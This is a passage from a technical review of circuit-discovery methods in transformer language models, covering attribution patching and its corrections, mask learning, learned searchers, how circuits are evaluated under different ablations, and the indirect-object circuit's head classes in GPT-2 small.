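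True patching effects gave better circuits than EAP or EAP-IG on some tasks. In the indirect-object task, with logit difference as the metric, circuits built from true patching effects soon passed 0.8 faithfulness as edges were added, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6. But in a task on word categories, such as recognising that diamonds are gems, EAP-IG with KL divergence reached full faithfulness at 2,000 edges and true patching effects did not. Exact scores for individual edges therefore don't guarantee the best circuit. EAP-IG also outperformed EAP in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, where Hanna and colleagues left out true patching because it required too much computation.

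### Correcting the gradient estimate

Relevance patching keeps EAP's formula but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique with its own rules for passing a prediction's score back through each layer. *RelP* (2025) compares both approximations with activation patching on 100 indirect-object prompts in eight models, the largest being Qwen2-7B. Relevance patching came closer to activation patching's results, mainly for the residual stream and the outputs of MLP layers. All the prompts came from one task, so relevance patching's advantage on other behaviours is less certain.

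Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, keep the gradient and add the next term of the approximation. If patching changes a component's activation by $\delta$, then

$$\text{effect} \approx \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

where the Hessian $H$ describes how the gradient itself changes as the activation moves. Take $M(a) = 4a - a^2$ and a patch that moves $a$ from 0 to 1. The true effect is 3. The gradient alone gives 4, and the second term subtracts 1. Computing the whole Hessian would be far too expensive, but the formula needs only its product with $\delta$, which takes one extra backward pass per component.

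This curvature comes mostly from the layers after the patched component. Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation between the curvature of a neuron's own activation function and that of the full network ($r = 0.04$). Correcting with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction.

For large changes, a single correction can overshoot. Zhang and Wang therefore also split the change into smaller steps and correct each one. They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

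| Model and task | Gradient only | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction barely helped in the factual-recall rows, which matter most for unlearning because it often targets facts. The type of corruption may be partly responsible, since these tests replaced a word with a random token. When Zhang and Wang used a plausible entity instead, the correction cut the error by 54% on GPT-2 and 59% on Pythia-410M.

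They also say that computing integrated gradients separately for each head would take about 25 GPU-days per task at 8 billion parameters, while the one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours. By their count, however, the five-step correction needs ten backward passes per head, as many as the integrated gradients they call infeasible, so only the one-step version saves computing time. On smaller models, with equal compute, the five-step correction tied with integrated gradients on seven of nine tasks and won on two. EAP-IG needs less compute than either the correction or per-head integrated gradients because it scores all edges in the same few passes.

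A remedy that takes less compute is to patch a few components exactly and use the errors found there to adjust the other estimates. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that this is possible because a few components account for most of the error and each component's error stays similar across prompts for the same task.

### Learning a mask

Mask learning treats the search as a training problem. The model's weights stay fixed, and each edge gets a gate $Z$ between 0 and 1. An open gate passes on the edge's normal value and a closed gate passes on the corrupted one, so the input to component $v$ becomes

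$$\sum_u \big[Z_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - Z_{uv})\, z'_u\big]$$

Training adjusts all the gates together to keep the model's output close to the original while paying a penalty for every open gate.

A gate that could only be open or closed would have no useful gradient. Subnetwork probing, which *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) introduced, therefore uses a random gate that is nearly binary. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) gives the formula:

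$$S = \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log\frac{U}{1-U} + \theta\Big)\Big), \qquad Z = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; 1.2\,S - 0.1)\big)$$

$U$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $\theta$ is the value that training adjusts, $\beta$ is a setting, and $\sigma$ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1. The gate is fully closed when $S$ is below 1/12 and fully open when $S$ is above 11/12. Between those values the gate has a nonzero gradient, which training can use to adjust $\theta$. Training minimises the task loss plus $\lambda$ times the expected number of gates that are not closed, so a larger $\lambda$ gives a smaller circuit. After training, a threshold sets each gate to 0 or 1.

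The original method put gates on individual weights to find the parts of a model that encode grammar. Conmy and colleagues adapted it to circuits by putting the gates on components, replacing zeros with corrupted activations, and training on KL divergence. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) puts a gate on every edge.

Training the gates together accounts for interactions between edges. With the redundant pair, closing one gate removes a penalty and barely raises the loss, but closing both raises the loss a lot, so training tends to keep one gate open. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that optimisation methods usually find sparser circuits than patching or gradient scores do. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* reports circuits in GPT-2 that are as faithful as those from earlier methods but have fewer than half the edges.

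Learning gates requires a full training run for each behaviour. Edge Pruning used 32 H100 GPUs for CodeLlama-13B, and it is slower than EAP on small datasets. Even very sparse circuits in large models can have hundreds of edges, which makes them hard to interpret. Because the gates are flexible, they may also fit something the model never learned. Conmy and colleagues tested this on "reset" networks, which lack the trained behaviour, and subnetwork probing still lowered its loss to some extent. They concluded that subnetwork probing is somewhat more likely than ACDC to find circuits that don't exist.

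IBCircuit learns its mask from clean inputs alone, whereas some other mask methods also need corrupted prompts. It keeps the circuit small by penalizing how much information passes through the mask.

### Searchers that learn from earlier searches

All these methods start again for each new behaviour. Two projects from 2026 train a searcher that can carry over what it has learned.

Khadka's MechRL uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. EAP-IG first reduces GPT-2 small's graph to the 3,000 highest-scoring edges. The program, called a policy, then removes 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges at a time, removes all the edges leaving one component, or stops. Each action is rewarded by the increase in

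$$\Phi = w\Big(1 - \frac{k}{3000}\Big) - \lambda \max(0,\ \tau - f)$$

where $k$ is the number of edges left, $f$ is the circuit's faithfulness, $\tau$ is now the target faithfulness, and $w$ and $\lambda$ are weights. The first term rewards smaller circuits. The second is a heavy penalty that applies only when faithfulness falls below the target.

Khadka trained one policy on twelve behaviours, made up of four variants each of three tasks, and tested it on seven others. For the comparison with other methods, the policy had 80 further rounds of training on each of the seven. The table gives the number of edges each method needed to reach a faithfulness of 0.9 (for EAP-IG, the better of two metrics):

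| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG with greedy search | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | 84 | 100 | 464 |
| Indirect object | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Gendered pronoun (new) | 67 | 100 | 390 |
| Simple syllogism (new) | 108 | not reached | 290 |
| Capital of a country (new) | not reached | 3,000 | not reached |

ACDC found the smallest circuit for nine of ten behaviours. MechRL used about 2,500 forward passes per search, fewer than ACDC, but its original training took about 600,000 passes and each new behaviour required about 40,000 more for additional training. Khadka does not claim that MechRL reduces computation overall, and these figures are no reason to prefer it for finding a single circuit.

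Between 30% and 50% of the edges the policy kept would have been left out of a circuit of the same size chosen by EAP-IG score alone. Deleting those edges lowered faithfulness on nine of ten behaviours, so the policy had learned useful information that the EAP-IG ranking lacked. This is further evidence that gradient rankings place some necessary edges too low.

In Graph Circuit Learning, a supervised approach, Tan and colleagues train a graph neural network, a model that passes information between connected parts of a graph, to predict which edges belong to a circuit. The network's inputs include each edge's clean and corrupted activations and gradients. Training needs examples with known circuits, which nobody has for ordinary language models, so they used small transformers trained to carry out known programs, with 25 model-task pairs for training and 16 for testing.

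The method's median area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was 0.946. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen circuit edge scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit. The median fell to 0.926 when information could not pass between edges, a small difference that fits the argument that edges should be judged together. A mask method fitted separately to each case, without any known circuits, scored 0.950, so learning across cases has not yet improved accuracy. The largest test graph had 1,520 edges, less than a twentieth of the number in GPT-2 small.

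### Cost, approximation and scale

Seth and colleagues' software library, CircuitKIT, provides thirteen discovery algorithms through one interface, and they recommend EAP-IG as the default. They tested six of the algorithms, including ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and IBCircuit, on GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. They tested the other seven, including relevance patching, only on GPT-2 with the indirect-object task. The table below gives the largest model for which the studies above state a size. The second-order correction scores components, while most of the other methods can score edges.

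| Method | Cost for each behaviour | Main approximation | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Up to one forward pass per edge | Deletes edges in a fixed order | 1.4 billion parameters |
| EAP | Two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair | Treats the model as linear near the clean input | 2.8 billion |
| EAP-IG | About five times EAP | Averages gradients over blended inputs | 2.8 billion |
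| Relevance patching | Similar to EAP | Replaces gradients with fixed propagation rules | 7 billion |
| Second-order correction | Two backward passes per component for each step | Ignores terms beyond the second | 9 billion |
| Edge Pruning | A training run over all the gates | Uses nearly binary gates during training | 13 billion |
| MechRL | About 2,500 forward passes, plus training | Searches only 3,000 edges chosen by EAP-IG | GPT-2 small (124 million) |
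| Graph Circuit Learning | One prediction, after training on known circuits | Assumes new circuits resemble the training examples | Small artificial models (up to 1,520 edges) |

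## How to test whether a circuit is the right one

Search methods often disagree about which edges belong in a circuit, and ordinary language models have no known correct circuit to compare against. Researchers therefore test a circuit by running it alone, or by removing parts of it and observing what the model does. Wang and colleagues, who mapped the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, proposed faithfulness, completeness and minimality as criteria, which later work has adopted in various forms.

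### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when only the circuit $C$ runs normally, and let $F(M)$ be the full model's. Write $C \setminus K$ for the circuit with a set of components $K$ ablated as well. The criteria are:

$$\text{faithfulness:}\quad |F(M) - F(C)| \text{ is small}$$
$$\text{completeness:}\quad |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C$$
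$$\text{minimality:}\quad \text{for every } v \in C, \text{ some } K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\} \text{ makes } |F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ large}$$

Completeness requires the circuit and the model to respond alike when both lose the same parts. To see why this matters, suppose components A and B can each raise the logit difference to 3, and both together do no better than one:

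| Components ablated | Full model | Circuit {A} | Circuit {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit {A} is perfectly faithful. But ablating A takes the circuit to 0 and leaves the model at 3, because B then does what A did. An unlearning method that changed only A would leave the behaviour intact.

The same example shows why the minimality formula needs the set $K$. In the circuit {A, B}, ablating either A or B alone changes nothing, so testing one component at a time would make both look redundant. If $K$ already contains B, ablating A as well lowers the score from 3 to 0.

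*Explaining the Explainer* (van Breda and Acar, 2026), a study of a transformer that writes mathematical formulas to fit data, uses simpler definitions. It calls a circuit complete if removing it from the full model pushes performance below a threshold, and minimal if removing any single component lowers the circuit's performance enough. No circuit in the example above can pass both tests, because {A} fails completeness and {A, B} fails minimality. A component that looks redundant may be a backup, so someone planning an edit shouldn't drop it just to make the circuit smaller.

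In GPT-2 small, the full model's average logit difference was 3.56 and the indirect-object circuit came within 0.46 of it, hence the often-quoted figure of 87% faithfulness. Wang and colleagues could not test completeness on every subset, so they sampled. Random subsets and whole groups of similar heads gave small differences between circuit and model, but a greedy search for bad cases found subsets where the two differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the full model's average logit difference. They also tried a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that lower the right name's logit. Judged by faithfulness alone, this circuit was better than the larger one, since it came within 0.1 of the full model, but it was easier to show that it was incomplete.

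Some search methods are bound to miss such backups. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls a pair like A and B an OR gate. EAP finds neither input to such a gate, and ACDC and mask learning find only part of it. Searches based on denoising find every input to an OR gate but miss inputs to AND gates, where both inputs are necessary. Anyone who wants to remove a behaviour, not just describe it, therefore has a reason to use both noising and denoising.

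### How the ablation changes the verdict

Results on all three criteria depend on how the ablation is done. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same indirect-object circuit with different ablation methods. Ablating edges instead of whole components raised the circuit's score. Ablating at every word position, instead of only the positions the circuit leaves out, lowered it. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Depending on the combination of methods, the circuit that had scored 87% could score above 100% or below 0%.

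The score also depends on whether results are averaged before or after they are converted to percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging the differences first gives 2 out of 2.5, or 80%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. A good average can also hide poor matches on individual prompts, and Miller and colleagues found wide variation of this kind in the real circuit. In unlearning, an edit could therefore work on average while the model still gives the unwanted answer to many prompts.

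The disagreement arises partly because different ablations test different tasks. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer, built from a program, that computes the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only information about position. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resample ablation preserves this information and the edge looks unnecessary, whereas zero ablation destroys it and the edge looks essential. An earlier evaluation had used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer for three search methods that relied on resampling, and all three appeared to fall short. When Miller and colleagues used a correct answer that matched the ablation and had every method score edges, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

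This is also how a change of ablation can reverse the ranking of methods, the danger that Seth and colleagues warn about. Here is an invented case. One method finds every edge that carries names but omits the position edge, and another keeps the position edge but misses a name edge:

| Ablation used in the test | Circuit without the position edge | Circuit without one name edge |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | 95% | 80% |
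| Zero | 20% | 75% |

Both rows are correct. Resample ablation tests how the model picks the right name given everything else about the sentence, while zero ablation also includes the components the model needs to process any sentence of this kind.

Some ablations can't show whether a circuit is the right one. When van Breda and Acar replaced every component's activation with its average over corrupted inputs (mean ablation), their model still had "add" among its top three predictions 99% of the time. No circuit for "add" could then pass their completeness test, because the behaviour remained even with every component ablated. When they scored circuits for the logarithm by accuracy, the same search returned 50 components with mean ablation and 84 with resampling.

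Someone planning to edit a circuit should test it with the ablation that most resembles the edit. Deleting a component also removes any constant signal it supplies to other tasks, and testing only with mean or resample ablation won't reveal the effect of that loss. Gradient-based unlearning doesn't closely resemble any standard ablation, so the edited model needs separate tests even if the circuit scored well.

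### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Faithfulness can also mislead when the ablation stays the same. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether it picks the better of two circuits of equal size. They used four tasks with published circuits, which served as references and set the size of the circuits to compare:

- Choosing the indirect object: 963 edges in GPT-2 small.
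- Continuing a span of years with a later year: 235 edges in GPT-2 small.
- Completing Python documentation: 24 edges in a four-layer model.
- Predicting the letters of an acronym: 8 heads in GPT-2 small.

They added ten small models with known circuits from a benchmark called InterpBench.

Each circuit received two scores. The first was ordinary faithfulness, measured by KL divergence on 100 prompts. The second, $Q$, measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model on 100 new prompts, including when the model was wrong. (For the years task, $Q$ measured how often the circuit chose a later year.) The "worse" circuit in a pair is the one with the lower $Q$. It reproduces the model's behaviour less well on new prompts, but does not necessarily contain the wrong mechanism.

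Geng and colleagues ran four search methods 30 times per task and compared the distinct circuits that each method returned. Edge-SP is subnetwork probing with a gate on every edge. The table shows how often faithfulness preferred the worse circuit on the four published tasks, and how many percentage points of $Q$ that choice cost on average:

| Method | Resample ablation: wrong choices | Average cost | Zero ablation: wrong choices | Average cost |
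|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 | 44.1% | 4.1 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 | 37.6% | 1.4 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 | 39.9% | 1.4 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 | 42.9% | 11.8 |

Under resampling, faithfulness was a useful but imperfect guide. Choosing at random would pick the worse circuit about half the time when the two differ. Most mistakes also made only a small difference. With 100 test prompts, one point is about one prompt, so some of these reversals may be noise. The two scores also measure slightly different things, since KL divergence compares all the probabilities and $Q$ depends only on the chosen answer.

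The zero-ablation results look worse, but $Q$ always used resampling. Part of the disagreement may therefore arise because each ablation tests a different task, as Miller and colleagues described.

The search methods are only one source of the problem. Geng and colleagues made rival circuits by swapping parts of the published ones for components from outside them, and choosing by faithfulness under resampling still gave the wrong circuit in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs, depending on the task. They explain this by noting that a circuit's components normally work alongside the rest of the model. Ablation changes the inputs those components receive, and a circuit can score well because it works well on the unusual inputs.

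To test this, they took 100 pairs that faithfulness had ranked wrongly on both sets of prompts and restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs. In 60 of them, restoring about 5% of the groups of incoming connections was enough. The result supports their explanation, but they could try up to 50 sets of signals for each pair, and the restored signals may supply information that the circuit could not compute itself.

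A published circuit can also be a poor match for the model. The reference circuit for Python documentation matched the model's answer on only 34% of the new prompts, compared with 99% for the indirect-object circuit. It makes sense to check a circuit's answers on new prompts before editing the model, and to treat a small lead in faithfulness over another circuit as weak evidence that it is the right one.

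### When different edges carry the same mechanism

Running the same search on a new sample of prompts can return a different circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) drew four sets of 1,000 examples from one pool of about 10,000 and found that EAP-IG's circuits changed from set to set. A variant called CEAP gave more stable circuits with similar faithfulness. Settings can matter even more. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), changing how EAP-IG combined scores and patched activations produced a circuit for the years task in a Llama model that had an overlap of only 0.086 with the typical circuit (the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit). Seth and colleagues, by contrast, describe EAP-IG's circuits as highly stable across samples. This may be because their software scores components or neurons,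 while the other two studies compared edges.

Low overlap could mean that the model uses different mechanisms for different inputs, or that the search picks arbitrarily among edges that do the same job. Makou and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations using a task in which the model must copy a word that followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt. They divided words into four bands by how common they were in the training data, added a mixed condition, and ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits.

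They then tested whether edges found in only one condition helped only there. They added these edges to the core that all five conditions shared, and measured the gain in accuracy on the other conditions as a share of the gain on the edges' own condition:

| Pythia model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Gain carried over to other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% |
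| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |

Two runs on the same word-frequency band produced edge sets that differed almost as much as those from different bands, and edges supposedly specific to rare words helped with common words nearly as much. When Makou and colleagues swapped internal states between bands, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. They conclude that the different edge sets carry the same mechanism.

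The researchers also checked that their tests could detect two mechanisms when two existed. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token: copy an answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, and circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. Overlap alone therefore can't show whether two different edge sets are versions of one mechanism, but they can be treated as such when each works on the other's inputs.

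In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words reached 92% accuracy on common ones, but circuits found on common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the rare-word circuits being larger. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement also found that edges carried over between frequency bands. However, both tasks are narrow, and all the models come from one family.

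A single search found enough edges to switch the behaviour off, which is reassuring for editing. Removing any one of the 75 circuits reduced copying accuracy to 0.44% or less. But in the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three runs on the same band, and many of the others may be replaceable. Keeping only the edges shared by all five conditions was too strict, since they recovered just 14% of that model's circuit accuracy. In the four larger models, keeping the edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the shortfall. Makou and colleagues therefore recommend running the search at least three times and keeping the edges that most runs select.

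If a search selected edges, testing whole components can overstate the circuit's accuracy. Keeping every outgoing edge of the components in the shared core raised its accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points. Edges outside the circuit also matter for unlearning, because changing a head's weights can alter what it sends along all its outgoing edges. An edit based on a circuit with few edges can therefore affect much more of the model.

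Researchers can also build stability into the search. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a method that guarantees a circuit will survive limited changes to the dataset. Across 100 image categories, circuits from repeated runs had an average overlap of 0.97. The circuits came from vision models, so the result may not carry over to language models.

### Models with known circuits

The most direct test is to run the discovery method on a model whose circuit is known. Tracr, the tool behind the "x"-counting transformer, compiles a program into a transformer's weights. *InterpBench* (2024) instead trains 86 small transformers to carry out known circuits, which makes their weights more like those of ordinary models. On these models, ACDC identified the true circuits much better than subnetwork probing, and the difference between ACDC and EAP-IG was not statistically significant.

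Models with known circuits can expose a bad method. On one InterpBench task, Geng and colleagues found that EAP's circuits matched the model's answers only 26% of the time on average, compared with 100% for EAP-IG's. A known circuit must still be translated into the units the search uses. One circuit listed with 30 edges needed 587 edges in Geng and colleagues' graph to reproduce the original computation.

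Success on these models is weaker evidence. They are very small, and each has only one circuit, while a language model uses the same components for many tasks. InterpBench therefore can't show whether a method separates a dangerous ability from a useful one that shares its components, which is what unlearning requires. Ordinary models also seem harder to judge. With all four search methods combined, faithfulness under resampling chose the worse circuit in 18.0% of pairs on Geng and colleagues' published tasks and 8.7% on InterpBench. (LACUNA, a benchmark for unlearning, addresses a related gap by using knowledge whose storage location is known.)

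The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or *MIB* (2025), provides a common test for search methods, with a public set of examples for development and a private one for the final ranking. It measures faithfulness at several circuit sizes and scores each method by the area under the resulting curve, so a method can't win on its result at a single favourable size. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on MIB, reports that combining several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. The benchmark makes methods easier to compare, but a ranking by faithfulness still depends on the ablation and can favour the worse circuit.

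### Whether a single right circuit exists

Better tests may never narrow the candidates to a single circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for the researchers to check every possible circuit. One network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many different subgraphs reproduced its output without error, and each could have several valid interpretations.

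Starting from a candidate algorithm did not single out one explanation either. XOR of $a$ and $b$ can be computed as "$a$ or $b$, but not both" or as "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$", which have different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms by changing an intermediate value in the algorithm and the matching activations in the network, then comparing the outputs. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, each in several places. In statistical terms, the explanation is not identifiable, because the evidence that the field's criteria call for fits more than one answer.

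Makou and colleagues' results suggest that the problem persists at 1.4 billion parameters, at least for the choice of edges, although the richer behaviour of large models might have ruled out more candidate circuits.

One reply is that the circuits may still agree at a coarser level. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that some differences are trivial, such as adding a variable that never affects the output, and compares interpretations at a chosen level of abstraction. In the copying task, the edges varied from run to run, but induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token recurred in the shared core. "The model copies with induction heads" could then be a sound explanation even if no list of edges is final. This answers only part of the objection, because the two XOR algorithms differ in their steps as well as their wiring.

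Méloux and colleagues discuss another reply, which is to accept any explanation that predicts what the model will do or lets people control it, even if that explanation isn't unique. This standard suits unlearning, where a circuit is useful if editing it removes the intended behaviour and leaves other behaviour intact. It is also demanding, because an edit has to change particular weights, and agreement about the algorithm doesn't determine which ones. The components that carry out an algorithm can also change as training continues.

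## How components are grouped by function

A circuit identifies the components that matter for a behaviour, but not what each one does. To work that out, researchers group components by what they compute, how they combine with one another, or which tasks depend on them. The same attention head can belong to a different group under each criterion. A grouping is useful for planning an edit if it helps researchers predict what the model will lose when a group is removed.

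### What each head computes: the indirect-object circuit

The founding case is the 2022 study of GPT-2 small by Wang and colleagues. The model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A person could find the answer by listing the names, discarding the one that appears twice and giving the one left over. Wang and colleagues sorted 26 attention heads into seven classes that together do roughly this. A head "attends to" a word when it gives that word a high attention weight, and the "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John:

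| Class | Heads | Where it acts | Attends mainly to | What it adds there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | "went" | The "John" just before | The preceding word was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Second "John" | First "John" | Where the name appeared before |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | "went" | Where the name appeared before |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Final "to" | Second "John" | Which name and position to avoid |
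| Name mover | 3 | Final "to" | "Mary" | A higher logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Final "to" | The names | A lower logit for the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Final "to" | Varies | Little, until the name movers are off |

Wang and colleagues found the name movers by path patching and then tested what these heads did. The more a name mover attended to a name, the more it raised that name's logit (a correlation above 0.81). The researchers also calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a single name. For all three name movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The heads therefore copy names in general, not just the right answer. The negative name movers passed the same test 98% of the time when the researchers reversed the sign of their output.

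The S-inhibition heads are the four that steer the name movers' attention away from "John". To find out what information they send, Wang and colleagues replaced their outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Some alterations changed the repeated name, and others changed where its first mention stood. A simple sum fitted the results with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

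$S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the heads supply the position of the name to avoid and −1 if they supply the other name's position. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the name to avoid, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. When the position is reversed and the name is correct, the formula gives −1.32, compared with a measured value of −0.99. The model then prefers "John", so the position matters more than the name.

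The position comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. Patching in their outputs from sentences with a different position lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching in outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. Wang and colleagues confirmed the attention patterns of the main heads in these classes, and of the previous token heads, on sequences of random tokens, but did not check the weights to see how the duplicate token heads detect a repetition. Induction heads usually help predict the word that followed an earlier occurrence of a token, but here later heads use their output to locate the earlier "John".

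The classes do not include the MLP layers. The model still performed well when any single MLP layer except the first was removed, but it could not do the task when all the MLP layers after the first were removed.

If the model finds the answer by discarding a repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra length was not the cause. They acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

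### What later work revised

Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative name movers make the model's predictions less confident, which would limit the loss when those predictions are wrong. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reproduced the circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium and found one negative head. This head attended only to the second mention of the repeated name and lowered that name's logit, which helps with the task. In path patching, it affected the logit difference more than any other head. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) follows other research in describing the negative heads in GPT-2 small as performing copy suppression, meaning that they lower the logit of any name that earlier heads have begun to copy.

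Copy suppression also changes the explanation of why GPT-2 small copes so well without its name movers. Erramilli removed whole classes by mean ablation and compared the joint effect with the sum of the separate ones. A positive number is a drop in the logit difference, and a negative number is a rise:

| Classes removed | Separate effects | Sum | Measured together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers and backups (one sentence template) | 0.463 and 0.350 | 0.813 | 1.869 |
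| Name movers and negative name movers (average of eight sets of prompts) | 0.304 and −2.270 | −1.966 | −0.136 |

The first row shows the known backup effect. In the second, the loss from removing the name movers is 0.30 with the negative heads intact and 2.13 with them removed. Without the name movers, the negative heads have less to suppress, which offsets much of the loss. This interaction was larger than the one between name movers and backup heads in all eight sets of prompts, so backup heads explain only part of the model's recovery. The backup class is also mixed, since only four of its eight heads closely resemble name movers.

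Erramilli also tested whether the classes predict the effect of removing other combinations of heads. A statistical model based only on the number of heads removed from each of the name mover, backup and negative classes explained 75% of the variation in the logit difference on combinations it had not seen. A model with a separate effect for every head explained 76%, so treating the members of a class alike lost little accuracy. Adding terms for interactions between the classes raised the figure to 91%. The classes therefore predict the effects of removal on this task if their interactions have been measured, although the test used only one sentence template.

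The classes can also show what a search has missed. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) reports that EAP drops some S-inhibition heads from small circuits because these heads work together and receive low individual scores. Using EAP only to make a generous first selection, and then pruning that selection, kept all four heads.

Other work has found limits to how far the circuit generalises. Makou and colleagues cite one study in which it fails systematically on certain inputs, and another in which circuits traced for individual prompts cluster into families. But they also cite evidence that indirect-object circuits are consistent across Pythia models of different sizes.

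### When the attention pattern is the only evidence

Testing each head as thoroughly as Wang and colleagues did takes a lot of work, and it is tempting to label heads by their attention patterns alone. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tried this on three models with about a billion active parameters. Xu selected heads whose attention matched a class from the indirect-object circuit, mean-ablated them together, and measured the change in accuracy on the same task in percentage points:

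| Pattern of the removed heads | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Name mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

In the name mover and S-inhibition tests, removing the same number of random heads from the same layers changed accuracy by an average of between +3 and −11 points. Some of the selected groups therefore mattered far more than random heads, but the label did not predict which groups would. In Pythia, the heads that attended to the right name weren't needed, perhaps because earlier layers had already computed the answer.

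Removing the S-inhibition heads from OLMoE cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95 but left accuracy almost unchanged, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the effect. An edit could similarly weaken a behaviour without changing the model's answers.

These results count against labels based on attention alone, but not against Wang and colleagues' classes, which also rested on path patching and tests of the heads' outputs. Xu's measurements also warrant some caution, because Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name on only 57% of prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%.

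### How components combine: AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* groups edges by how a receiving component responds to its inputs. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER gate sums them. A small artificial transformer shows how a network can implement each type. Two heads send their outputs to a component that receives their sum, $x$:

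$$\text{AND: } \max(0,\,x-1) \qquad \text{OR: } 1-\max(0,\,1-x) \qquad \text{ADDER: } x$$

Each head outputs 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, except that the second head outputs 1.5 in the ADDER case:

| First head | Second head | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| On | Off | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Off | On | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising starts with both heads active and switches one off. Switching off either head drops an AND gate's output to 0, but an OR gate's output stays at 1 because the other head still works. ACDC, EAP and other searches that use only noising therefore miss at least one branch of an OR gate.

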